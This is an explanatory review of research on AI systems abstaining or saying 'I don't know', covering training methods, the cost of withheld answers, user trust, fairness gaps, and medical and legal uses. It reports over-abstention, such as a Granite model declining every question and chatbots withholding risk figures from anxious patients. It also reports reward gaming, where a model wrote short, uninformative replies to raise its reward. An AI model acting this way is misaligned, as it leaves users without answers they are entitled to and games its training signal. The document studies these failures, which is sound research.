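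With α = 2, coverage for the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the model's confidence from its internal activations with a simple probe. They haven't tested whether a model could learn to state its confidence in words. In effect, their fix replaces abstention training with selective answering.

### RLEC: following a target in the prompt

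TruthRL fixes the balance between errors and abstentions during training, so the model can't follow the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed including in each question. Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT) was an earlier attempt to train a model to follow such targets. It varied the target from question to question and set the penalty for errors to match, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the target.

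He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the failure to the division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only two different rewards, a high one H and a low one L, and a share ρ of the answers get the high one. Then

average = ρH + (1 − ρ)L

standard deviation = (H − L) × √(ρ(1 − ρ))

A high-reward answer is (1 − ρ)(H − L) above the average. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels H − L and leaves an advantage of

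√((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

For a low-reward answer, the result is −√(ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)). The size of the penalty has disappeared from both. In the group with two abstentions and six errors, the penalty for an error is 1 at a target of 0.5 and 9 at a target of 0.9:

| | "I don't know", target 0.5 | "I don't know", target 0.9 | Wrong, target 0.5 | Wrong, target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the division | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
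| Without it | +0.75 | +6.75 | −0.25 | −2.25 |

Groups with all three outcomes keep some information about the target, but they were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size from eight to sixteen didn't help. Che and colleagues found the same effect in a different way. When a model rarely answers, a typical mixed group has one answer and several abstentions, so training favours answering when confidence is above 50%, regardless of the penalty the designer chose.

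The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division. But without it, the penalties for questions with high targets are so large that these questions dominate the updates and make training unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies every reward for a question with target t by (1 − t)ᵇ. Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number doesn't change whether answering is worthwhile, so the ideal threshold stays at t.

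When b is 0, the rewards are unchanged. When b is 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so no penalty exceeds 1. But the advantage of abstaining then differs little between targets. In the same group, it is 0.375 at a target of 0.5 and 0.675 at 0.9. The model barely learned to distinguish the targets with b fixed at 1, and its abstention rate fluctuated sharply when b was fixed at 0. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1, so the model learns to distinguish the targets early and training stabilizes later.

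The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 examples. Half were mathematics problems and half were questions with documents, some of which had the relevant paragraphs removed. They tested the models on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ERT or TruthRL hardly responded to the target. RLEC is thus the first of these methods to let a user adjust abstention in the prompt, though at the highest target the smaller model's answers were about nine points less accurate than requested.

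The results behind the averages differ widely between subjects. The table shows how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. Exceeding a target counts as a shortfall of zero. A model whose answers were always wrong would have an average shortfall of 45 points.

| Benchmark | Smaller model's accuracy when it answers everything | Shortfall, smaller model | Shortfall, larger model |
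|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 70.5% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 19.8% | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions with documents) | 67.6% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science subjects) | 67.4% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 36.2% | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (recall of facts) | 14.2% | 25.9 | 20.9 |
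| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 4.8% | 38.1 | 36.8 |

The 9.0 for AIME may be harmless. The scoring counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that met every other target and declined every question at 0.9 would score exactly 9.0. The failures on recall are real, because each model's average score was below zero on both recall tests and it would have done better by declining every question. He and colleagues attribute the poor results to missing knowledge, but missing knowledge is a reason to abstain. The training examples may be a better explanation, since none of them tested recall of obscure facts.

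When told to answer everything, both models trained with RLEC were about as accurate as models trained only for accuracy. They were also about as good at choosing what to decline as models trained with RLCR, a method that rewards accurate confidence reports and needs an outside threshold to decide when to abstain. At equal coverage, neither method had consistently lower risk on the larger model. RLEC's advantage is finer control. Its abstention rate on competition mathematics responded to changes of 0.01 in the target, while the RLCR model reported its confidence only in steps of 0.1.

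### Rewarding abstention as much as a right answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that doesn't require a reference answer. The software retrieves web pages related to the model's reply, and a second model checks whether the reply contradicts them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a right answer.

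Under this reward alone, the best policy would be to never answer. The method works because it starts from a model that already answers most questions and uses the KL term to keep it close to its original behaviour. The easiest way to increase the reward without changing much is to keep the good answers and replace the bad ones. When the KL term was too weak, the model instead increased its reward by writing very short, uninformative replies.

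After this training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It declined 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. When forced to guess, it was slightly more accurate than before on both sets, so the training had not made it less able to answer.

The same reward works on longer texts, where a model can leave out a doubtful claim instead of declining the whole request. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

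### Announcing the reward without training

Companies that only rent access to a model can't retrain it, but they can describe a reward in the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. The prompt also requested a confidence score and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The researchers made the models guess on the questions they had declined, to check what they had withheld.

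On PopQA, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 97% to 56% and its risk from 53% to 36%. Zong and colleagues report that, at equal coverage, the prompt was 28.7% better at selecting which questions to decline than a threshold on the model's stated confidence. That figure averages a 78% gain for Llama 3 8B, a 16% gain for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini. Designers therefore have the strongest reason to use the prompt when they are working with a weak model.

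The models didn't answer in the way that would maximize their points. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but its risk stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 should have stopped it answering at all, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. The announced reward encourages abstention in general, but designers have to measure its effect because they can't calculate it from the points.

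### Side effects

The same reward can affect two models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and the reward for abstaining varied.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: "I don't know" | Qwen3-4B: right | Qwen3-4B: "I don't know" |
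|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

Granite's constant abstention may have been the best response to the reward rather than a training failure. Abstaining gave 0.3 points, so answering had a higher expected reward only when confidence was above 65%. Granite got 46.8% of the questions right before training, so if its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, abstaining every time would have given the highest expected reward. Qwen's 67.5% was just above the threshold. Designers should therefore check a model's accuracy before choosing the reward. The test used only about 100 questions, so these percentages are rough.

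Combining methods can make over-abstention worse. Jha and colleagues trained Granite with R-Tuning, then with reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics problems. With no reward for abstaining, the model declined 96.1% of the problems and solved 1.9%, whereas it had solved about half before any training. After reinforcement learning alone, Granite never abstained. It had almost never abstained on these problems before training, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

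Training on one kind of question can also reduce performance on another. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama with TruthRL's reward on the Google questions, its share of right answers fell from 55.8% to 39.0% on a biomedical test and from 64.3% to 53.4% on a set of varied reasoning tasks. KARL's model got 57.7% and 62.5% right on the same tests, which suggests that much of this loss is avoidable. A developer who tests only the subject used in training may not notice the loss.

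### What companies have published

Some large AI companies now argue publicly for this kind of training. Researchers at Meta co-wrote the TruthRL paper, which calls for training that rewards truthfulness instead of accuracy alone. The RLEC paper, which comes partly from ByteDance's Seed laboratory, argues that users should be able to state in the prompt how reliable they need the answers to be. Both groups released their code. Their main experiments used open-weight models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, and neither paper describes using the method in a commercial assistant.

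## What a withheld answer costs

Every rule for setting a threshold or a reward needs a figure for the cost of an abstention. That cost depends mostly on what happens to the question next. The system may refer it to a person, search again, or ask the user for a missing detail. The user may turn to a less careful source or give up.

### Pricing the fallback

In the example of 1,000 questions, the gate released 50 errors and withheld 250 answers, 150 of them wrong. Suppose again that each error costs $100. Using a fallback has an expense f, which includes fees and delay, and the fallback also makes errors of its own. If it gets a share e of the withheld questions wrong, and an error costs k, each abstention costs

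a = f + e × k

By Chow's cost rule, the gate is worth having if a is less than p × k, where p is its rejection precision. This means that

f < (p − e) × k

If the fallback is wrong as often as the withheld answers were, the gate isn't worth having even when the fallback is free.

Suppose an expert charges $20 per question and gets 96% of the withheld questions right. Each abstention then costs $24. If the expert has a long queue, the answers may be just as good, but the delay might cost the user another $50 per question. A user with no expert might try a second assistant that has no gate and makes the same 150 errors, or might get no answer at all.

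| What happens to the 250 questions | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, so the user gets every answer | 800 | 200 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Prompt expert | 940 | 60 | 0 | $11,000 |
| Overloaded queue | 940 | 60 | 0 | $23,500 |
| Second assistant with no gate | 800 | 200 | 0 | $20,000 plus the user's time |
| Nothing, if each unanswered question costs $40 | 700 | 50 | 250 | $15,000 |
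| Nothing, if each unanswered question costs $80 | 700 | 50 | 250 | $25,000 |

The gate does more harm than good once the delay costs more than $36 per question. Its coverage and risk are 75% and 6.7% in all five rows that have a gate, so a team can't detect this from those measures. To measure the cost, the team has to follow a sample of withheld questions to the end and record how long each user waited, where the eventual answer came from, and whether it was right.

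A further search takes little effort, but the system needs another fallback in case the search finds nothing. The user turning to a second assistant is a realistic risk. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of AVA, an assistant for policy and development research that can reply "I don't know". Participants generally preferred that reply to speculation in high-stakes work, but one warned that they would turn to Google if AVA repeatedly abstained.

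### What reaches the reviewers

Abstention can save reviewers a lot of time if the system handles most cases itself. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that checks wildlife photographs for animals and refers about 1% of them to people. They estimate that reviewers would need at most 3 hours a month for the roughly 1,000 referred photographs, compared with 302 hours for all 109,000. The 302-hour figure appears to allow ten seconds for every photograph, although the researchers estimate one second for an easy one. If easy photographs took one second each, checking everything would take about 33 hours, so the system would save about 30 hours a month instead of 300.

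The photographs left for people are also the hard ones. The AI was right on 97.8% of those it kept and would have been right on only 57.7% of those it referred. When 198 online participants looked at a selection of the referred photographs with no information about the AI, they got 58.4% right, where guessing would get 50%. In the project's earlier records, individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on a broader mix of photographs, though the comparison is rough because they were different people. The online participants also tended to fail on the same photographs as the AI.

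An expert's usual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a referral will work. If the expert in the example got 40% of the withheld questions wrong instead of 4%, the $20 fee alone would cancel the gate's entire benefit. Average handling times are a poor guide for the same reason, since Bondi and colleagues allow five to ten seconds for a hard photograph.

### How people decide after an abstention

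Designers often estimate the combined accuracy of a person and an AI from decisions that people made without AI. This assumes that the abstention itself doesn't affect the person who receives the case. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption by showing participants 80 referred photographs, each with a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both, or neither.

The notice alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suggest that the notice led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they didn't record how long people took. Adding the prediction removed most of the benefit. The published averages imply an accuracy of about 59% with both. When participants saw a wrong prediction without the notice, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing.

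In medicine, an abstention had a less welcome effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each condition had its own treatment. An AI predicted each condition separately. For one group of clinicians, it withheld all the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place.

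These are the results for the conditions with predictions that the system would withhold:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments, which may be the more harmful error in this illness. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still shown may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. This could explain why the results differed from those of the wildlife study, where each photograph needed only one decision.

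Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in clinical work and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians. Every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the main result.

### Trust in the answers that get through

A gate that works makes the released answers more reliable, so people have some reason to trust them more. But people may then stop checking for the errors that remain.

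*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that abstentions make people trust a system's other answers more. In the experiment, 599 people each saw 18 questions with true answers, false answers and, in most groups, two or four abstentions. They rated the answers as about equally accurate whether or not the system ever abstained. They were right not to give higher ratings when it did, because half of the answers were false in every group. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond after weeks of using a system whose abstentions did remove errors.

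Behaviour in an earlier experiment suggests the same. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For some groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

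People relied no more on unhedged answers from a system that sometimes hedged than on answers from one that never did, so they were not treating a missing hedge as a sign that the answer was right. On questions where the AI gave a wrong answer with no hedge, participants got 43.6% right if the system used first-person hedges elsewhere, 32.8% if it used impersonal ones, and 33.0% if it never hedged. People with no AI did better than all three groups, getting 64.7% of the same questions right.

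Abstention may affect trust differently in people who consider themselves experts. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and twice saw "No advice available." Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

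Among the 115 people who rated their own expertise highest, seeing the system abstain raised acceptance of that advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the difference to abstention sparing confident users the effort of weighing advice against their own judgement. But the comparison group, instead of seeing the two abstentions, was told to choose a particular option when another was just as good, so the benefit may come partly from avoiding unhelpful advice. All the advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether abstention would also make confident users accept more bad advice.

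Clarifying questions, often the most natural fallback, made people less careful in an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The 180 participants each reviewed three plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, and two of the three plans broke a stated requirement. People who had first answered two clarifying questions accepted 52% of the flawed plans unchanged, compared with 39% for people who had not. They also spent less time reviewing each plan, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81.

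They also accepted more of the sound plans (76% against 61%), which is partly reasonable because the plans reflected preferences they had just given. More worryingly, they accepted 60% of the flawed plans when the flaw concerned a topic the questions had covered, and 43% when it didn't. For example, someone who had just chosen to install the lock themselves might overlook a two-week delivery time when the deadline was one week. A system that resumes after a clarifying question should therefore check the new answer as strictly as the first.

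### Who receives fewer answers

Average coverage can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions come from people writing in a second language, and the gate withholds answers to 100 of those questions and 150 of the other 800. Coverage is then 50% for the first group and 81% for the second, while the reported figure is 75%.

Abstention can also widen the accuracy gap between groups on the questions a model does answer. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, applied confidence thresholds to models on five image and text datasets. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy every time, but it helped the groups with the lowest accuracy least. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to half raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group and from 65%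 to 75% for the worst. In a test of hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

A confidence threshold removes only the errors a model makes with low confidence. One of the models was built to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of the fluid. It may then be confident but wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients matter most, because some may not have been diagnosed or treated. A stricter threshold keeps these confident errors and discards less certain answers, some of which are right.

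Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group once they had trained the model to be about equally accurate for all of them. This training requires data labelled by group, which developers often lack.

Research on language models has paid more attention to policy refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests more often when the requests named certain marginalised groups, which may protect those groups. In *VISTA* (2026), one model that answers questions about images declined 50.8% of the time when the person pictured was Asian and 35.4% of the time when the person was Black, mostly with a disclaimer about judging by appearance. Four of the six models tested almost never declined.

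Raw gaps like these can mislead. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points out that some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a test set, which raises their refusal rates. After adjusting for this, it reports small gaps, of up to 2.16% in one model. A fair audit of abstention likewise needs to compare groups on questions of similar difficulty and with similar evidence available.

The clearest evidence that AI systems answer patients unevenly comes from *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025), published in JAMA Network Open. It used simulated patient questions about what words such as "rare" and "common" mean when they describe a medical risk, and counted a reply as an abstention if it gave no number. With 800 questions per model, the abstention rate was 93.5% for ChatGPT-4o, 93.0% for Gemini 2.0, 76.1% for Grok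 2.0 and 30.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The models abstained more often when the patient sounded anxious (odds ratio 4.63) and when the condition was severe (odds ratio 3.25). An odds ratio multiplies the odds rather than the rate, so at a ratio of 4.63, a model that abstained on half of the calm questions would abstain on 82% of the anxious ones. For Claude, the published figures imply a rise from about 19% to 43%, assuming half of the questions used anxious wording.

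Lack of knowledge can't easily explain this pattern, because a patient's anxiety doesn't change what is known about the meaning of "rare", and the models could give a number when the researchers told them to. Still, abstaining wasn't always worse than answering. European guidelines for describing side effects define "common" as 1% to 10%, but the models that gave a figure put it between 16.5% and 65.5% on average. A better reply would have given the official range and explained that many people use the word for much higher risks. The researchers tested the models in March 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

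When a system abstains more often for some groups than for others, the harm can be worse if those groups also have fewer other places to turn. If a chatbot abstains, a patient who can call a doctor loses a few minutes, but a patient without a doctor may have no other way to get an answer.

### What an abstention message should contain

A useful message tells the user what the system searched, what is missing and what to do next. If a tenant asks the letting agency's assistant how much notice they must give, it might reply, "I searched your lease and the March amendment. Neither states a notice period. I have sent your question to the lettings office, which will reply by Tuesday."

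The first part lets the tenant notice that the search missed a later amendment, an error that an evidence gate can't detect. The second makes clear that the documents don't give a notice period, which doesn't mean that the tenant can leave without notice. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study may have made a similar mistake, taking the AI's abstention on a condition to mean that the patient didn't have it. The third part reduces the chance that the question goes unanswered. Code should fill in the document names and the reply date from the system's records, so that the model can't invent them.

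Nahar and colleagues compared a bare "I am unable to answer that question" with versions that gave a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. When 2 of the 18 replies were abstentions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four abstentions, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The two reasons worked about equally well. Neither version told people where else to look, which one of AVA's users wanted.

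Satisfaction is a questionable target for these messages, however. Nahar and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions, whether or not the abstention gave a reason, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. A developer who chose between messages by satisfaction alone would choose a guess over an abstention. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would give people a real task, vary the three parts of the message, and measure how many people eventually reach the right answer and how long they take.

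### Hedged answers

Instead of withholding a doubtful answer, a system can give it with a warning. Users would then have seen the 100 right answers that the gate in the example withheld. Users also know things the system doesn't, such as how much an error would matter and whether they can check the answer. Someone settling a bet may be happy with a guess.

The objection is that people don't discount a hedged answer enough. In the medical experiment, participants agreed with 73.4% of the answers that carried a first-person hedge, although half of the system's answers were wrong. People who never saw the AI's answers gave the same ones 58.4% of the time. An answer also discourages people from looking elsewhere. About 93% of participants without AI searched the web, compared with 34% of those who saw a first-person hedge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026)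 also reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong.

The figures from Kim, Liao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when a hedge is better. The table gives the share of questions that participants answered correctly.

| | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| First-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
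| Impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Compared with no answer, a first-person hedge gained 11.3 points when the AI was right and lost 12.7 when it was wrong. It therefore helps on average if the AI's chance of being right is above 12.7 ÷ (11.3 + 12.7), or about 53%. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is 76%. The withheld answers in the example were right only 40% of the time, so abstaining would be better. On logic problems, about 66% of the answers that Ling and colleagues' models withheld would have been right, so a first-person hedge might have served users better.

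These break-even points are uncertain because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, and the people without AI never saw an abstention message, which might have changed how they searched. Those people could also look things up. When an AI abstains, someone who can't look things up has to guess, so a hedged answer becomes more useful.

The wording of a hedge matters as well. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's". The first hedge has almost the same effect as an abstention, so a designer who wants people to consider the answer needs a milder hedge.

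A system with a good confidence score can both hedge and abstain. It could answer without a warning above 90% confidence, add a hedge between 60% and 90%, and abstain below 60%. Its developers would set the exact limits by testing the wording on the system's own users.

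## Medicine, law and tax: when the trade is justified

The right limits differ between fields, depending on how much harm an error does, whether anybody notices it in time, and who handles the questions the system declines. In breast screening, radiologists already read every mammogram, so a case that an AI system declines gets the reading it would have had anyway. Few other uses in medicine, law or tax have such a good fallback.

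### Mammograms left to radiologists

If screening misses a cancer, the woman may not find out until she has symptoms or attends her next examination. A false alarm means more tests, worry and sometimes a biopsy. In Germany's screening programme, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman.

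Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites where radiologists could choose to use an AI system. The system used two thresholds to tag 56.7% of examinations as normal, because they looked very unlikely to contain cancer, and another 1.5% as very suspicious. If a radiologist saw nothing wrong with a very suspicious examination, the software displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The system made no prediction for the remaining 42%.

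Radiologists who used the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the system had tagged normal, or about one in 7,700.

Those 20 cancers help to show what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations that the AI confidently tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Recalls would have fallen by 15%, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. The estimate leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which only a follow-up of two to three years can reveal.

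The study was not a randomised trial. Some radiologists used the AI software for the examinations tagged normal and switched to their old software for the rest, so the researchers reweighted the data to make the groups comparable. Some of the extra cancers were an early form that might never have become dangerous. The study also compared the whole system with no AI, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from abstaining. An earlier analysis of past examinations, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), is more relevant to that question. According to Eisemann and colleagues, it found that referring uncertain cases to radiologists gave better results than either the AI or a radiologist alone.

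RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a bolder version that Dutch researchers tested on past examinations. The AI made the final decision, including whether to recall the woman, on the 38% of examinations where it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, against 6.7 for two radiologists reading everything, with almost the same recall rate. The AI was also much better at separating cancers from normal examinations when it was certain than when it was not (AUROC 0.96 against 0.87).

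The Dutch AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Unequal coverage can do harm when people have no alternative, but these women would get the standard reading by two radiologists.

Even a well-chosen threshold needs maintenance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without affecting patients' care, its thresholds needed recalibrating because the data differed from the earlier test data.

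### Guideline questions

When a doctor asks a chatbot about a treatment guideline, usually no one else checks the answer. If the chatbot invents a recommendation and the doctor doesn't notice, a patient may get the wrong treatment. If it declines to answer, the doctor can check the guideline, which usually takes minutes.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, asked five models 50 questions about the 156-page German guideline for mouth cancer, with and without relevant passages from it. An automated judge compared each answer with the correct one, with no indication of whether the model had been given the passages. It found false or invented content in 42% of the answers without the passages and 4% of those with them. On 25 further questions, the rate fell from 32% to 1%.

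Three experts in oral surgery also rated the answers. They weren't supposed to know which ones had used the guideline, but when asked to guess, they were right 98.5% of the time, so Vollmer and colleagues give the experts' ratings less weight. The judge isn't fully independent either, because the researchers validated it against the same experts. In an earlier round, experts found hallucinations in only 1.3% of the answers that the model Mistral Small gave without the guideline, but the judge later put that model's rate at 36%. A large improvement is likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

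This improvement came from better answers, since the system had no gate to withhold bad ones. It also makes a gate less useful. Suppose a gate catches 80% of the answers with false content and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. For every 100 answers written without the guideline, it would withhold about 34 bad answers and 6 good ones, a rejection precision of 85%. With the guideline, it would withhold about 3 bad answers and 10 good ones, a precision of 25%. That may still be worthwhile when a wrong answer could lead to the wrong operation and an abstention causes a few minutes' delay, but it would not be for less serious errors.

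A model may answer most questions in a subject without knowing it well. Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, gave two models from 2024 more than 24,000 medical questions with an "I do not know" option. Across types of disorder, they found no significant correlation between how often a model answered and how often its answers were right. A hospital would therefore need to measure risk separately for each specialty.

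### Summaries of patients' records

Software can withhold single sentences from a clinical summary instead of the whole text. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, scored each sentence by how strongly the model's attention focused on particular parts of the source as the model wrote it. Attention is how a model weighs earlier text when choosing the next word. A low score suggests that the sentence has no clear source. In one example, the lowest-scoring sentence said that the doctor had stressed the need for further investigation, which the doctor never did.

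With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model trained further on medical data, 61.7% of the text was faithful to the source. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% raised this to 72.6%. Withholding 40% raised it to 76.8%, and withholding 60% raised it to 80.4%. These figures are enough to work out how faithful each part of the text was:

| Part of the text, by score | Faithful to the source |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 18% |
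| Second fifth | 60% |
| Third fifth | 70% |
| Highest two fifths | 80% |

For the lowest fifth, the rejection precision is 82%, about twice what withholding text at random would achieve. For the second fifth it is only 40%, so most of the extra text a stricter threshold withheld would be good.

The same method worked poorly with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. Withholding up to 60% of its text raised faithfulness from 62.2% to only 64% or 65%. When the threshold left less than 20% of the text, faithfulness fell below its original level. A simpler score, based on each sentence's similarity to the source, was better at ranking Qwen's text.

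Another language model labelled the sentences as faithful or unfaithful, and it counted partly supported ones as unfaithful, so the true error rates may be lower. But if the measured rates are roughly right, more than a quarter of the text that HuatuoGPT kept after the first cut was still unfaithful, and a doctor would have to check everything it kept. Yan and colleagues suggest highlighting the doubtful sentences for review. This is safer than deleting them, because omitting an allergy from a summary can be as dangerous as inventing a symptom.

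### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Leaving out necessary advice may do more harm than giving wrong advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice online. For each case, three doctors rated the potential harm of taking or omitting each of many possible actions. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test.

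An evidence gate can do little about these errors. Even a perfect one, which removed every harmful recommendation and kept every sound one, would leave more than four fifths of the severe errors. A real gate would also remove some sound recommendations, creating new omissions.

Wu and colleagues also found that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the advice of any system they tested. If patients got no care when a system abstained, a system that always abstained would therefore be more dangerous than the worst one they tested. Selective abstention could still help if it withheld only advice that was more dangerous than doing nothing.

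These figures describe possible harm, since no patient received the advice. The automated grader was also strict and often counted an action as omitted if the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so many patients could probably have waited for a specialist.

Referring a question to a doctor isn't always safer than answering it. In a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians, Wu and colleagues found that AI assistance improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below those of the best models working alone. Physicians often left out the AI's good recommendations. A generalist may therefore be a weak fallback for a question that needs a specialist.

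Records of patients with acute poisoning show a similar pattern. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, records written by two AI models had an average of 1.45 and 1.62 omissions each, compared with 0.68 in records written by physicians, while all three groups had about the same number of fabrications. A stricter check for fabrication would target an error the models made no more often than physicians, and might increase omissions, which they made more than twice as often.

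In an emergency, delay can do as much harm as a wrong answer. A parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets can't wait for a specialist to reply. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), which scores the harm from withheld medical help, gives the most weight to situations in which minutes matter, though it is about policy refusals. An assistant that can't tell whether the dose is dangerous should still tell the parent to call the emergency services or a poison centre. Ordinary code can add that instruction regardless of the model's confidence.

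### Legal research tools

Many legal errors never reach a court, where an opposing lawyer would have a strong reason to look for them. A client may sign a contract or give up a valid claim because of bad advice, and discover the mistake years later or never. If a research tool abstains, the lawyer can still search a legal database in the usual way, though the client may have to pay for the extra time.

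In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial research tools on 202 questions, including bar exam problems, questions about recent changes in the law, and requests based on a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined, gave an irrelevant reply, or made a correct statement without citing anything.

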